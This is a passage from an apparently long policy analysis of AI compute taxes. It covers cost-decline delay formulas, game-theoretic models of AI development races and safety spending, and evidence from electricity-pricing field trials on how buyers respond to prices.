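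| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A tax that rose as loss fell would be highest for GPT-4.5, although o3 is more capable. A given improvement in loss also doesn't always bring the same improvement in capability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The rise in capability scores has sped up much less.

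Developers could also manipulate a model's loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit on loss but point out that it must be possible to build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly. Kaplan argues that customers don't pay for low loss, so making it worse costs a developer almost nothing. A broad capability index would be a better basis for a tax, because a developer could lower its score only by selling a worse product or lying. But officials would have to keep replacing the benchmarks as models mastered them.

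### The delay a constant tax buys

Whichever unit a government chooses, the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

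The effect of this on a tax is simple to work out. Suppose a task costs C today and the cost falls at a continuous rate g, so that after T years it is C × e^(−gT). A tax at rate t multiplies this by 1 + t. A buyer who will pay at most P starts buying when

(1 + t) × C × e^(−gT) = P

Solving for T gives

T = ln(C/P)/g + ln(1 + t)/g

The first term is the wait without a tax, and the second is the delay the tax adds. The second term doesn't depend on C or P, so the tax postpones every price level by the same amount of time.

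A buyer who will pay $1 for a task that costs $8 today waits just under ten months if the cost falls 13-fold each year (g = ln 13, or about 2.56). A 100% tax extends the wait to 13 months.

| Yearly fall in cost | Delay from a 20% tax | Delay from a 100% tax | Delay from a 900% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52%, Zhu's quality-adjusted token price | 3.0 months | 11.4 months | 38 months |
| 70%, from research on token buyers | 1.8 months | 6.9 months | 23 months |
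| 92% (13-fold), Roodman's average | 0.9 months | 3.2 months | 10.8 months |
| 99% (75-fold), when a capability is new | 0.5 months | 1.9 months | 6.4 months |

The last row comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the same research by Roodman and Bye (2026). They find that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At those rates, a 100% tax would delay access at a given price by about 1.9 months at first and 5.4 months later on. The tax would therefore delay the spread of capabilities least when they are newest, which is awkward for a government worried about new ones.

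The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Roodman tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score, while Zhu's index covers prices across the market. Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to ordinary work. If the price of a completed task has stopped falling, g is zero, and a buyer priced out by a tax would stay priced out for as long as the price stayed flat.

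Under a constant tax rate, the taxed price falls just as fast as the untaxed one and eventually drops below any given level, so the tax doesn't cap capability. To hold the taxed price constant, the government would have to raise 1 + t at rate g. If the untaxed price falls 13-fold a year, a tax that starts at zero would need to reach 1,200% after one year and 16,800% after two. Even halving the rate of decline would take a tax of about 260% after one year and 1,200% after two.

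A tax fixed in dollars per operation grows relative to the price of an operation as that price falls. If the price halves every two years, a tax that starts at 100% of the price becomes 200% after two years and 400% after four. But better algorithms reduce the number of operations a developer needs, and therefore the tax it pays. A fixed cap on operations has the same weakness, because better algorithms let a developer do more within it.

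The formula assumes that buyers bear the whole tax and that the tax leaves g unchanged. The second assumption may well be wrong, in either direction. Expensive compute gives developers a reason to look harder for savings, which would raise g. But if research depends on compute as heavily as Kaplan thinks, a tax on research compute could lower it. Suppose the tax reduces the rate from g to h. A price that buyers would otherwise have reached in T years then arrives later by

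ln(1 + t)/h + T × (g/h − 1)

If prices fall 13-fold a year, a 100% tax would delay a price otherwise two years away by 3.2 months. If the tax also slowed progress by 10%, the delay would be 6.3 months. The delay from slower progress grows the further away the price is, so in the long run it far exceeds the delay from the higher price. Nobody seems to have measured how much a tax would change the rate of progress.

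### Cheaper use is not cheaper frontier training

Roodman's figures describe the cost of using a model to do something models can already do, not the cost of training the next frontier model. Developers' spending has risen while the price of existing capabilities has fallen sharply. Anthropic's compute bill was $433 million in 2023 and has been growing about fourfold a year.

For training, the nearest equivalent to g is the rate at which better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At the best guess, these gains offset a 100% tax on training compute in 3.6 months. Across the range, they take between two months and a year.

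For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's published methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. At that rate, efficiency gains would offset the same tax in about 13 months. The test covered only pretraining, at a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The finding about data also matters for a tax because a better set of documents can improve a model without adding to the compute bill.

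Some of these savings require an existing model to copy, and a developer trying to do something new has none. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with about 3% of its training compute. But someone had to train the larger model first, so a tax on frontier training might also slow the later fall in prices.

Some methods also save more compute as training runs get larger. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements are like this, a tax that kept runs small would also lower g. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that relying on such methods slows progress when compute stops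 growing, but guesses that the effect is small.

### Who gains from efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given capability costs less over time, so more people can train a model that has it. The performance effect is that the same budget buys more capability. The paper adapts this distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which was about data instead of compute.

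Their example has three developers: a very large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has a better model. If X is dangerous, officials first have to supervise one company, which they can do, and later a large number of people, which they probably can't.

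A tax on compute counteracts both effects, but it delays developers with growing budgets less. For a developer with a fixed budget, the delay is still ln(1 + t)/g. If the budget grows at rate s, the delay shrinks to ln(1 + t)/(g + s), because the extra money soon covers the tax. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a 100% tax delays the developer with a fixed budget by 3.6 months. A developer whose training budget grew fourfold a year, the rate at which Anthropic's total compute spending has grown, would face a delay of only 2.3 months.

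So a flat tax would hold back small developers for longer than the leaders. That could help give people enough time to prepare defences between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread, as Pilz and colleagues want. But it is a bad result for anyone who mainly wants to slow frontier development.

The leaders' advantage may be even larger than this, because they keep many of their best methods secret. The advantage shrinks on tasks where extra capability stops being useful, such as reading handwritten digits, which classifiers could do with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. If a leader publishes its model's parameters, followers need only enough hardware to run the model, so a tax on training no longer delays them.

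## Models of developers who compete: when a higher compute price slows a race

A formula for delay leaves out how AI developers react to each other. In the simplest economic model of a race, developers who care only about winning still buy less compute when it costs more, so a compute tax can work even though no developer wants to lose the lead. A higher price stops reducing purchases under narrower conditions, such as when winning takes a fixed amount of compute.

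### A contest for a fixed prize

In a contest, competitors spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize, and the losers don't get their money back. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys the standard version, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced. Suppose n developers compete for a prize worth V, such as the profits of market leadership. Each one's chance of winning is its share of all the compute they buy. If compute costs c per unit, a developer that buys x while its rivals buy y in total expects

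profit = V × x/(x + y) − c × x

It keeps buying until one more unit adds only as much to its expected prize as the unit costs:

V × y/(x + y)² = c

When the developers are identical, y is (n − 1)x, and this becomes

x = V(n − 1)/(n²c)

Each developer therefore spends V(n − 1)/n², whatever the price of compute. The prize and the number of rivals determine this budget, and the price determines how much compute it buys. The price elasticity of demand for compute is −1, so doubling the price would halve the compute each developer buys. Someone who saw only the budgets might miss this response, because spending would not change.

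With two developers and a prize of 100, each buys 25 units of compute at a price of 1. A 50% tax on both cuts this to 16.7 units each, but each still spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, so their expected profit stays at V/n², or 25. This holds only if the prize stays the same size, and the prize might shrink if the tax also made it more expensive to serve customers.

| | A's compute | B's compute | Total | B's chance of winning | A's profit | B's profit |
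|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 50% tax on both | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 50% tax on A only | 16 | 24 | 40 | 60% | 16 | 36 |

If only A pays the tax, B also buys slightly less compute than before, because A is now less of a threat. But A's profit falls by more than a third while B's rises by almost half, so A has a strong reason to oppose the tax or move abroad.

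In a race with more than two developers, a tax on one can drive it out. Corchón's condition for staying in the race implies that one of n identical developers quits when a tax on it alone reaches 1/(n − 2). With five developers, the threshold is 33%. The other four then raise their compute purchases from 16 units each to 18.75, so total compute falls only from 80 to 75. A country that taxed its one leading developer could therefore lose it while reducing worldwide compute by only 6%. Faivre and Cen similarly warn that higher costs may weaken a country's firms against foreign competitors.

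Bitcoin mining is an example of such a contest. *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2019) explains that the system pays rewards at a nearly fixed rate however much computing miners do, and that each miner's chance of the next reward is proportional to its share of the total computing. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) adds limited capacity, which weakens the response to price because each extra unit of computing costs a miner more than the last. If scarce capacity accounts for half the cost of the last unit, the elasticity for identical miners is −1/3 instead of −1. AI developers who are short of chips may also respond less to price.

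Dickson et al. note that subjects in laboratory contests routinely spend more than theory predicts. The formula may therefore underestimate how much compute developers buy, but this finding doesn't show whether they respond less to its price.

### When price has little effect

Suppose a developer needs 40 units of compute to have any chance of winning a prize worth 100, and with 40 units its chance is 50%. Those units are then worth 50 to the developer, so it will buy them at any price up to 1.25 per unit. If the price starts at 1, the developer still buys 40 units under a 20% tax but quits under a 30% tax. A government that didn't know the value of the prize couldn't tell in advance whether a tax would make the developer quit or leave its compute use unchanged.

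The model in Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has a similar cut-off. Two players each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Deployment costs a fixed sum I. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case the player who deploys first gets most of its value, V, and the other gets a share S. Otherwise, a disaster occurs and each player loses D.

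Tan finds that the size of the disaster has no effect on when they deploy. Each player compares going first with going second, and suffers the same expected loss from disaster either way. A player deploys as soon as V reaches

I/((1 − 2S)π)

although deployment has a positive expected payoff only once V reaches

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

With I = 10, S = 0.1, π = 0.5 and D = 100, the players deploy when V reaches 25, but deployment is worthwhile only once V reaches 133. A 100% tax on I raises the players' threshold from 25 to 50. Closing the gap completely would require a tax of 3,900%, which raises I to 400.

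Raising the loser's share of the prize from 10% to about 45% closes the same gap. Tan recommends sharing the prize and making developers liable for damage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also considers sharing the prize in a race where developers cut safety to get ahead. In the two-developer contest above, giving the loser a quarter of the prize would halve compute, as would a 100% tax on compute. A tax on profits would not change compute in that contest if developers could deduct all their compute costs, because it would reduce the prize and the cost of competing for it in the same proportion.

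A growing prize can hide the response to price. If the prize V doubles every year, a 50% tax cuts compute purchases by a third. Purchases return to their old level in about seven months, but they are still a third lower than they would have been without the tax. Corchón also covers a prize that grows with the total effort put into the contest. If each unit of compute adds 0.5 to the prize, the two developers buy 50 units each, and a 50% tax halves that. Developers buy more compute than they would if the prize did not depend on effort, but their purchases are also more sensitive to price.

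Fear of losing has a similar effect. Suppose each developer has the backing of a government that would count defeat as a loss of 100, on top of missing the prize. Each developer then buys 50 units without a tax and 33.3 with a 50% tax. The tax still reduces their purchases, but they buy more with it than purely commercial developers would without it. Each expects to lose 50 by competing, but continues because quitting would mean a certain loss of 100. If winning takes a fixed 40 units, the highest price they would pay per unit doubles to 2.5.

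A player may also want to win because it thinks its rival is careless. Tan calls this extra motive a saviour premium and calculates it as D times the difference between the two players' chances of deploying safely. If D is 100 and a player thinks its own chance is five percentage points better, the premium is 5. In a winner-takes-all race with I = 10, a 50% tax would only cancel out that premium. If the player thinks D is 1,000, the premium is 50 and the player would deploy at once. In this model, the players most worried about a disaster are the hardest to deter with a price.

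### Whether expensive compute makes AI safer

Developers also use compute for safety research, so a tax could make their models less capable and less safe at the same time. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this problem directly. In their model, each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

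odds of safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

Odds of 9 mean a developer has a 90% chance of not causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive its safety research and performance research are, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with compute. The parameter θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize of 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer loses d. In the main version any developer can cause a disaster, and in another version only the winner can.

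Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the equations by hand, so they wrote a program that starts with a guess at each developer's purchases. The program works out each developer's best response to the others and repeats this until the purchases stop changing. They tested their claims on a wide range of parameter values, mostly with two developers. These tests are good evidence of how the model behaves, but they acknowledge that the tests aren't a mathematical proof.

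For identical developers, they find that a higher compute price improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. The reason is easiest to see if each developer cuts both kinds of compute by half. The odds of safety are then multiplied by 2^(θβ − α). With α and β both at 0.5 and odds that start at 9, the results are:

| θ | Odds of safety after halving compute | Chance that a developer causes no disaster |
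|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 12.7 | 93% |

When θ is high, the developers' weaker models are safer even though they do less safety research. When θ is low, the loss of safety research matters more. (In the full model developers can also change how they divide their compute, but the direction of the effect is the same.)

The condition is hard to apply because nobody has good estimates of θ. Jensen and colleagues point out that there is far less research on how compute improves safety than on how it improves performance. A tax could exempt safety research, but only with audits like those Dean and Larsen describe. The model also assumes that developers choose once, know everything about each other and can't leave the race.

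### Cheaper compute for one developer

Governments might instead make compute cheap for a developer they trust, or exempt it from a tax. In this model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend heavily on safety. This assumes that performance matters only for winning. A developer that wanted more capable AI for its own sake would keep trying to build it even without competition.

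A smaller subsidy can reduce safety, because the rivals are still close enough to race. Jensen and colleagues modelled two developers, one twice as productive as the other at performance research, and halved the price for one of them. When θ was high, the safest choice was no subsidy, and the next best was to subsidise the more productive developer, because a longer lead reduced the pressure on it. When θ was low and either developer could cause a disaster, subsidising the less productive one was safer, because a longer lead for its rival would have pushed it to neglect safety.

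*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave this way. A rival's behaviour and a player's position in the race both influenced unsafe choices. But these results came from exploratory analyses, and each player risked only their own losses, so the experiment offers little evidence about risks to everyone else.

Subsidising the more cautious developer isn't reliably safer either. If developers disagree about how difficult safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the one who thinks it is harder makes the race safer when the disagreement is large. If they disagree about how bad a disaster would be, it is often safer to subsidise the less worried one, because a less worried developer cuts safety more to catch up when it falls behind. These subsidies are unconditional. A discount that a developer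 could keep only by proving its models were safe might work better, and Calero's plan to give companies a higher compute cap for an approved safety case is closer to that.

Whether restricting compute helps can also depend on the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. When there are few firms, extra resources may make development safer because firms can do more safety work. Dziuda concludes that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support them (UChicago Harris, 2026).

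Above the critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that quits would still suffer from any disaster its rivals caused. This also suggests why a company might race and ask for regulation at the same time, since a common rule would ease the pressure on every firm to race.

In the basic contest, a tax on compute leaves competitors' profits unchanged, so it doesn't reduce their number, but a fixed licence fee would. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, recommend taxing AI partly because a tax would lower the competitors' pay-off and raise the amount of research needed to compete. With a prize of 100, reducing the number of developers from five to three would cut total compute from 80 units to 67, although each remaining developer would buy more.

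### Spending the revenue on safety

A charge too small to slow developers might still pay for safety research. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a regulator that arranges deals between developers to share compute, data and some research. The regulator charges a fee equal to the expected damage from the faster progress each deal causes, and spends the money on AI safety. Developers take part voluntarily because the deals are worth more to them than the fee.

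That last condition may fail when the danger is greatest. Kapelko's formulas imply that developers will pay the correct fee only if the cost of a disaster is below

μ × (combined value of the two developers' AI)/(2λe^(−λτ))

where μ is the growth rate of that value, λ is the rate at which safety research succeeds and τ is the time before deployment. With μ at 30% a year, λ at 20% a year and τ at three years, a disaster can cost at most 1.4 times the developers' combined value. If it would cost ten times as much, the correct fee would stop every deal. This would be the right result for the deals, but it would raise no money for safety research. Kapelko also shows that expanding the scheme doesn't help if too much of the research it funds makes AI more capable.

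### How much time a higher price would buy

Even if developers cut their compute in proportion to a rise in its price, progress slows by much less. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers during a takeoff, the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. Halving the share of compute used for research extends it only to 22.1 months, because quadrupling compute only doubles the pace and developers' total compute keeps doubling every six months.

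Gan's model has no compute price, but combining its formula with the contest's elasticity of −1 gives a rough idea of what a tax would do:

| Price of compute | Research compute, compared with no tax | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100% | 18 months |
| 50% higher | 67% | 20 months |
| Twice as high | 50% | 22 months |
| 10 times as high | 10% | 33 months |
| About 800 times as high | About 0.1% | 69 months |

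The last row shows the pace the three developers would choose together if a common rule bound them all. At that pace the chance of a catastrophe is 4.1%, compared with 75% when they race. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are judgments rather than measurements. The small delay from a moderate tax follows from the assumptions about how research responds to compute and how fast compute grows, not from the 75%.

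If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan finds that the prize causes much of the racing. Without competition for it, the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule shrinks by more than 90%. The figure falls to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, and it is lower still if developers first take into account the risk they impose on each other.

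### Whether rivals will stop

Developers might stop, rather than just slow down, if they could see each other stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until they choose to stop for good. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built. If a firm assumes its rival's technology will stay where it is, it stops once the yearly probability of disaster reaches the percentage by which further progress would raise its profits each year. For example, if progress adds 20% a year to profits, the firm continues at a 10% yearly risk and stops at 20%. When the firms observe each other perfectly, neither goes past this point.

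This contradicts Tan's finding that the size of a disaster doesn't matter. The results differ because Tan's players expect the other to deploy even if they hold back, while a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh don't include the cost of compute, but it is simple to add. If development costs k a year and the firm discounts future profits at rate r, the firm continues only if progress raises profits by a fraction greater than the risk of disaster plus r × k/profit. If r is 10% and k equals the firm's current yearly profit, the firm in the example stops at a 10% risk instead of 20%. A tax on development would raise k and make the firm stop sooner.

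The tax would help less if firms couldn't see or trust each other. When a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by changing course alone. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be one that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better monitoring can make an early stop less likely at first, because a firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

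*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms choose their speed instead of only when to stop. If the risk of disaster is low, they can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown, but at intermediate risk, racing and slowing down together are both equilibria. Faster progress in safety makes slowing down easier to sustain. In the intermediate range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so a compute tax could leave them racing unless it also changed those expectations.

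## Field experiments with electricity prices: how much people respond and what information adds

The models of competition assume that buyers know what compute costs and adjust their purchases accordingly. Electricity companies have tested how real customers behave, often by choosing at random which households pay a new price. Because the choice is random, a clear difference in electricity use between those households and the rest is probably due to the price.

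*Different Prices for Different Slices* (Kahn-Lang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 140 analyses of time-varying electricity prices in the United States. On average, households that took part cut their peak demand by 16%. Results from individual analyses ranged from an increase to a cut of more than 50%, and the range was wide even among the most rigorous studies, so the average is a poor guide to how households will respond to any one tariff. Part of the variation depends on whether customers know the price has gone up, know what in the house is using electricity, and have a device that reduces their use automatically.

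### What a display adds

In *Knowledge is (Less) Power*, Jessoe and Rapson (2013) studied 437 households in Connecticut in the summer of 2011. They kept 207 on normal prices. The other 230 faced six price events, each lasting two or four hours, and 100 of these households, chosen at random, were also due to get a display showing their current electricity use, the price and their bill so far.

Three of the events added 50 cents to the price of a kilowatt-hour, an increase of about 250%, and households heard about them a day ahead. The other three added $1.25, or about 600%, with only 30 minutes' notice. Compared with households on normal prices, electricity use during the events changed as follows:

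| Events | Price alone | Price and display |
|---|---|---|
| All six | −4% | −14% |
| 50 cents more, a day's notice | −7% | −17% |
| $1.25 more, 30 minutes' notice | +1% | −8% |

Without a display, the average response was too small to distinguish from zero. People also responded less to the more expensive events (neither figure in the last row is statistically significant), probably because half an hour's notice is too short for someone who is out to act on it.

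Jessoe and Rapson think the display helped because it taught people how much electricity each appliance uses. Someone who has watched the reading jump when the air conditioner starts knows what to turn off. They doubt that the display just reminded people of the price, because the utility sent all the households facing events a phone call, text or email before each one. Among households that confirmed getting the message, those with a display cut their use by 16% and those without by 5%.

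Jessoe and Rapson's evidence for learning is weaker than their evidence that the display worked. Households that reported looking at it more than five times a week in the first month cut their use by about 25%, while those that looked one to five times barely changed. But households keen to save may look more often, and the handful that never looked cut their use most. The trial was also small, and 28 of the 100 households due to get a display didn't complete the trial, mostly because installation was hard to arrange. The results above include those 28. They estimate a larger effect, 17% across all six events, for households that got the display.

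In *Disaggregate Consumption Feedback and Energy Conservation*, Gerster, Andor and Goette tested the learning explanation more directly by showing some households their total electricity use and others their use by appliance. The second group saved a further 5% overall and 10% to 15% in peak hours, and had more accurate beliefs about how much electricity each appliance used.

*Assessing Californians' awareness of their daily electricity use patterns* (Zanocco, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compared what 186 Californians believed about the timing of their electricity use with their hourly meter data. Customers often don't know when they use power, according to Stanford University's summary of the study, *Consumers misperceive electricity use at home*. A customer like that could know the exact price and still not know what to change, and so could a firm that gets one monthly bill for AI used by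 dozens of employees and programs.

### Whether customers notice the price

A 2010 trial in Ireland put households on one of four time-of-use tariffs, with peak prices from 20 to 38 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. A control group kept paying 14.1 cents at all hours. Prest (2017), in *Peaking Interest*, analysed the results with a machine-learning method that searches more than 150 household characteristics for those that best separate strong responses from weak ones.

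How much households responded depended most on whether they knew their tariff had changed. Peak use fell by 8.9% on average. It fell by 10.3% among households that knew about the change, and by 14.6% among those that knew and also had a display. Among households that didn't know, it fell by 2.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no response. Income, education and the age of the house made no reliable difference, and households that used very little electricity at peak times didn't respond.

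About one household in eight was unaware, even though all had agreed to take part in a trial. Prest couldn't predict which ones and recommends informing everyone. The trial didn't assign awareness at random, so some of the gap may exist because people who follow their bills also like to save. The displays are better evidence that information itself makes a difference, because households did get those at random.

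Some customers notice prices but respond to the average price they pay per kilowatt-hour instead of the marginal price, which is the price of the last unit. Many tariffs make the two differ by charging more per kilowatt-hour as a household uses more during the month. Suppose the first 700 kilowatt-hours cost 10 cents each and any further ones cost 20 cents. A household that uses 1,000 pays $130, an average of 13 cents. Cutting its use by 100 would save it $20, but if it worked from the average, it would expect to save only $13.

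Ito (2014), in *Do Consumers Respond to Marginal or Average Price?*, found that households' electricity use followed the average price rather than the marginal price. Ito compared households on either side of the border between two Californian electricity companies, which runs through the middle of some cities. These households had similar homes and the same weather, but the companies had different price schedules, which changed in different ways over the years. The marginal price could therefore rise on one side of the border while the average price hardly moved, which let Ito separate the effects of the two prices.

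This is a quasi-experiment that relies on an accident of geography instead of random assignment, but it has the advantage that nobody volunteered. It suggests that a tariff with steep upper steps will save less than its designers intend, because customers respond to the average price, which includes all the cheaper units below those steps. Calero's steeply rising tax on research compute also depends on firms responding to the marginal price. A large developer has staff who can calculate it, but a small firm that looks only at its monthly total might respond much less.

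### Thermostats that respond on their own

Bollinger and Hartmann (2018), in *Information versus Automation and Implications for Dynamic Pricing*, studied 2,210 households served by a utility in the southern United States in the summer of 2011. The utility gave some households a web portal showing their use and the price, some a display, and some a thermostat that could automatically turn down the air conditioning when the price rose. Households with the thermostat chose in advance how much comfort to give up to save money. The 2,210 households included a control group that paid a flat 8.4 cents, or slightly more for heavy users.

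Half of the treatments used time-of-use prices, with a peak price of 23 cents. The others used variable peak prices, which the utility set the day before at between 4.5 and 46 cents. On both plans, the price rose to 46 cents in critical hours.

| Technology | Cut in critical hours, time-of-use plan | Cut in critical hours, variable plan | Elasticity when the price changes from day to day |
|---|---|---|---|
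| Web portal | 11% | 9% | −0.04 |
| Display | 14% | 9% | about −0.04 |
| Automatic thermostat | 31% | 32% | about −0.25 |

The last column needed a separate method because the utility assigned each household to one plan for the whole summer and charged the most on hot days, when demand was high anyway. A household that turned its thermostat up by two degrees when it joined, and never looked at a price again, would still save the most electricity on those days, so it would seem to be reacting to the price.

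To separate the two, Bollinger and Hartmann used the control group's demand as a measure of how much electricity people wanted in a given hour. They then compared hours in which this demand was similar but prices differed. Households with a portal or display had made one lasting change and used nearly the same amount whatever the price was. Households with automatic thermostats used less when the price was higher, although the response was generally smaller on very hot days.

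This contradicts Jessoe and Rapson less than it might seem to. The southern trial shows that a display adds little to a web portal. It can't show what information adds to a price alone, because every household on a new price had at least the portal. Some of the response in Connecticut may also have been a lasting change that saved more electricity on hot days, as Bollinger and Hartmann suspect.

Whether the lack of day-to-day response matters depends on the aim. A grid operator facing a power shortage one afternoon needs customers, or their devices, to react to that afternoon's price. A government that wanted to reduce AI use permanently might need only one lasting change. A provider with a sudden shortage of chips is more like the grid operator, and would do better if its customers' software could automatically postpone jobs or send them to a cheaper model.

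### Volunteers and everyone else

Most of these results come from volunteers. In Connecticut, the utility emailed 60,000 customers and recruited 1,152 of them, and the households in the study were wealthier than average. Participants in both American trials were also protected from losing money, unlike customers who pay a tax. Jessoe and Rapson gave each household an account with $100 in it, deducted the extra cost of the events, and let the household keep the rest. The southern utility promised that nobody would pay more than they would have on the old tariff.

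In *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (2020), Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues measured how much difference volunteering makes. Their trial with the Sacramento Municipal Utility District ran in the summers of 2012 and 2013. The utility invited one random group of households to join a critical-peak plan, which charged 75 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 p.m. on 12 days each summer. It put another random group on the same plan and told them they could leave. A control group stayed on the standard tariff and heard nothing about the plan.

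About 20% of the invited households joined, while more than 95% of those enrolled by default stayed. The volunteers cut their use in critical hours by 0.66 kilowatts, or about 26%. By comparing the groups, Fowlie and colleagues estimated that passive customers, who wouldn't have joined but didn't leave, cut theirs by 0.24 kilowatts, or about 10%.

Default enrolment still saved far more in total because it reached many more people. Averaged over every household in the group, including those not on the plan, default enrolment saved 0.31 kilowatts and an invitation saved 0.13.

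A compute tax would resemble default enrolment with no way to opt out. The 10% figure is therefore a better guide to it than the 26% figure or Kahn-Lang and colleagues' 16% average, which combines different recruitment methods.

Fowlie and colleagues think most passive customers stayed because they weren't paying attention to the choice. Households that stood to save money on the new plans were hardly more likely to be on them. Of the households that left the critical-peak plan, 48% would have saved money on it without changing their habits. Ignoring the choice was reasonable, because the old and new bills would have differed by less than $10 a month for 96% of households.

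Some customers became more attentive over time. Passive customers on the critical-peak plan responded more in the second summer than in the first, while the volunteers' response faded. Households whose bills had risen by more than 20% in the first year made larger cuts in the second. The trial can't show what would have happened over ten years, but it gives some reason to think that a price people ignore at first may affect them once a large bill arrives.

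Persuading more people to volunteer is difficult. Users TCP (2026), a research programme on energy users, tested different emails on customers of the Irish utility Energia who had smart meters but not time-of-use tariffs. It concluded that turning interest into sign-ups will probably require an easier switching process, not just better messages. In 2018 and 2019, Sacramento's utility ran a heavy advertising campaign to tell its customers that they were about to move to time-of-use prices, according to Ag Data News' *Do Time-of-Use Prices Deliver Energy Savings at the Right Time?*.

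### How much more a higher price achieves

Faruqui, Sergici and Warner (2017), in *Arcturus 2.0*, combined 337 pricing treatments from 63 pilots on four continents to see whether customers cut more when the gap between peak and off-peak prices is wider. They fitted this formula:

peak reduction = a + b × ln(price ratio) + c × ln(price ratio) × technology

The price ratio is the peak price divided by the off-peak price. Technology is 1 if customers had a device such as a display or smart thermostat and 0 if they didn't. With b at 6.5 percentage points and c at 4.6, each doubling of the price ratio cuts peak use by another 4.5 points without technology and 7.7 points with it. Going from a ratio of 2 to a ratio of 4 therefore saves as much as going from 4 to 8, which takes a far larger price rise. (Faruqui and colleagues describe the result as a 6.5% cut for every 10% increase in the ratio,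 but in their formula a 10% increase adds only about 0.6 points.)

The pooled figures are probably too high for the general public. Volunteers made up the sample in 84% of the treatments. Faruqui and colleagues excluded treatments without a statistically significant effect from the regression, which removes many of the cases where a price did little. They also grouped displays with thermostats, although Bollinger and Hartmann found a large difference between them. *Do Customers Respond to Time Varying Rates* (Sergici, Faruqui and Tang, 2023) reports that an expanded version of the database had 397 results by the end of 2022.

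In the Irish trial, by contrast, Prest found that households responded to having a peak price but hardly at all to how high it was. The results may differ because the highest ratios in the pooled data tend to come from critical-peak events. These are short, rare and announced in advance, so customers may be reacting to the announcement as much as to the price. The four Irish tariffs were all ordinary time-of-use schedules, and households got their tariff at random, which makes the comparison between price levels cleaner. But the Irish peak prices covered a much narrower range. Kahn-Lang and colleagues note that earlier reviews also disagree about whether the ratio matters.

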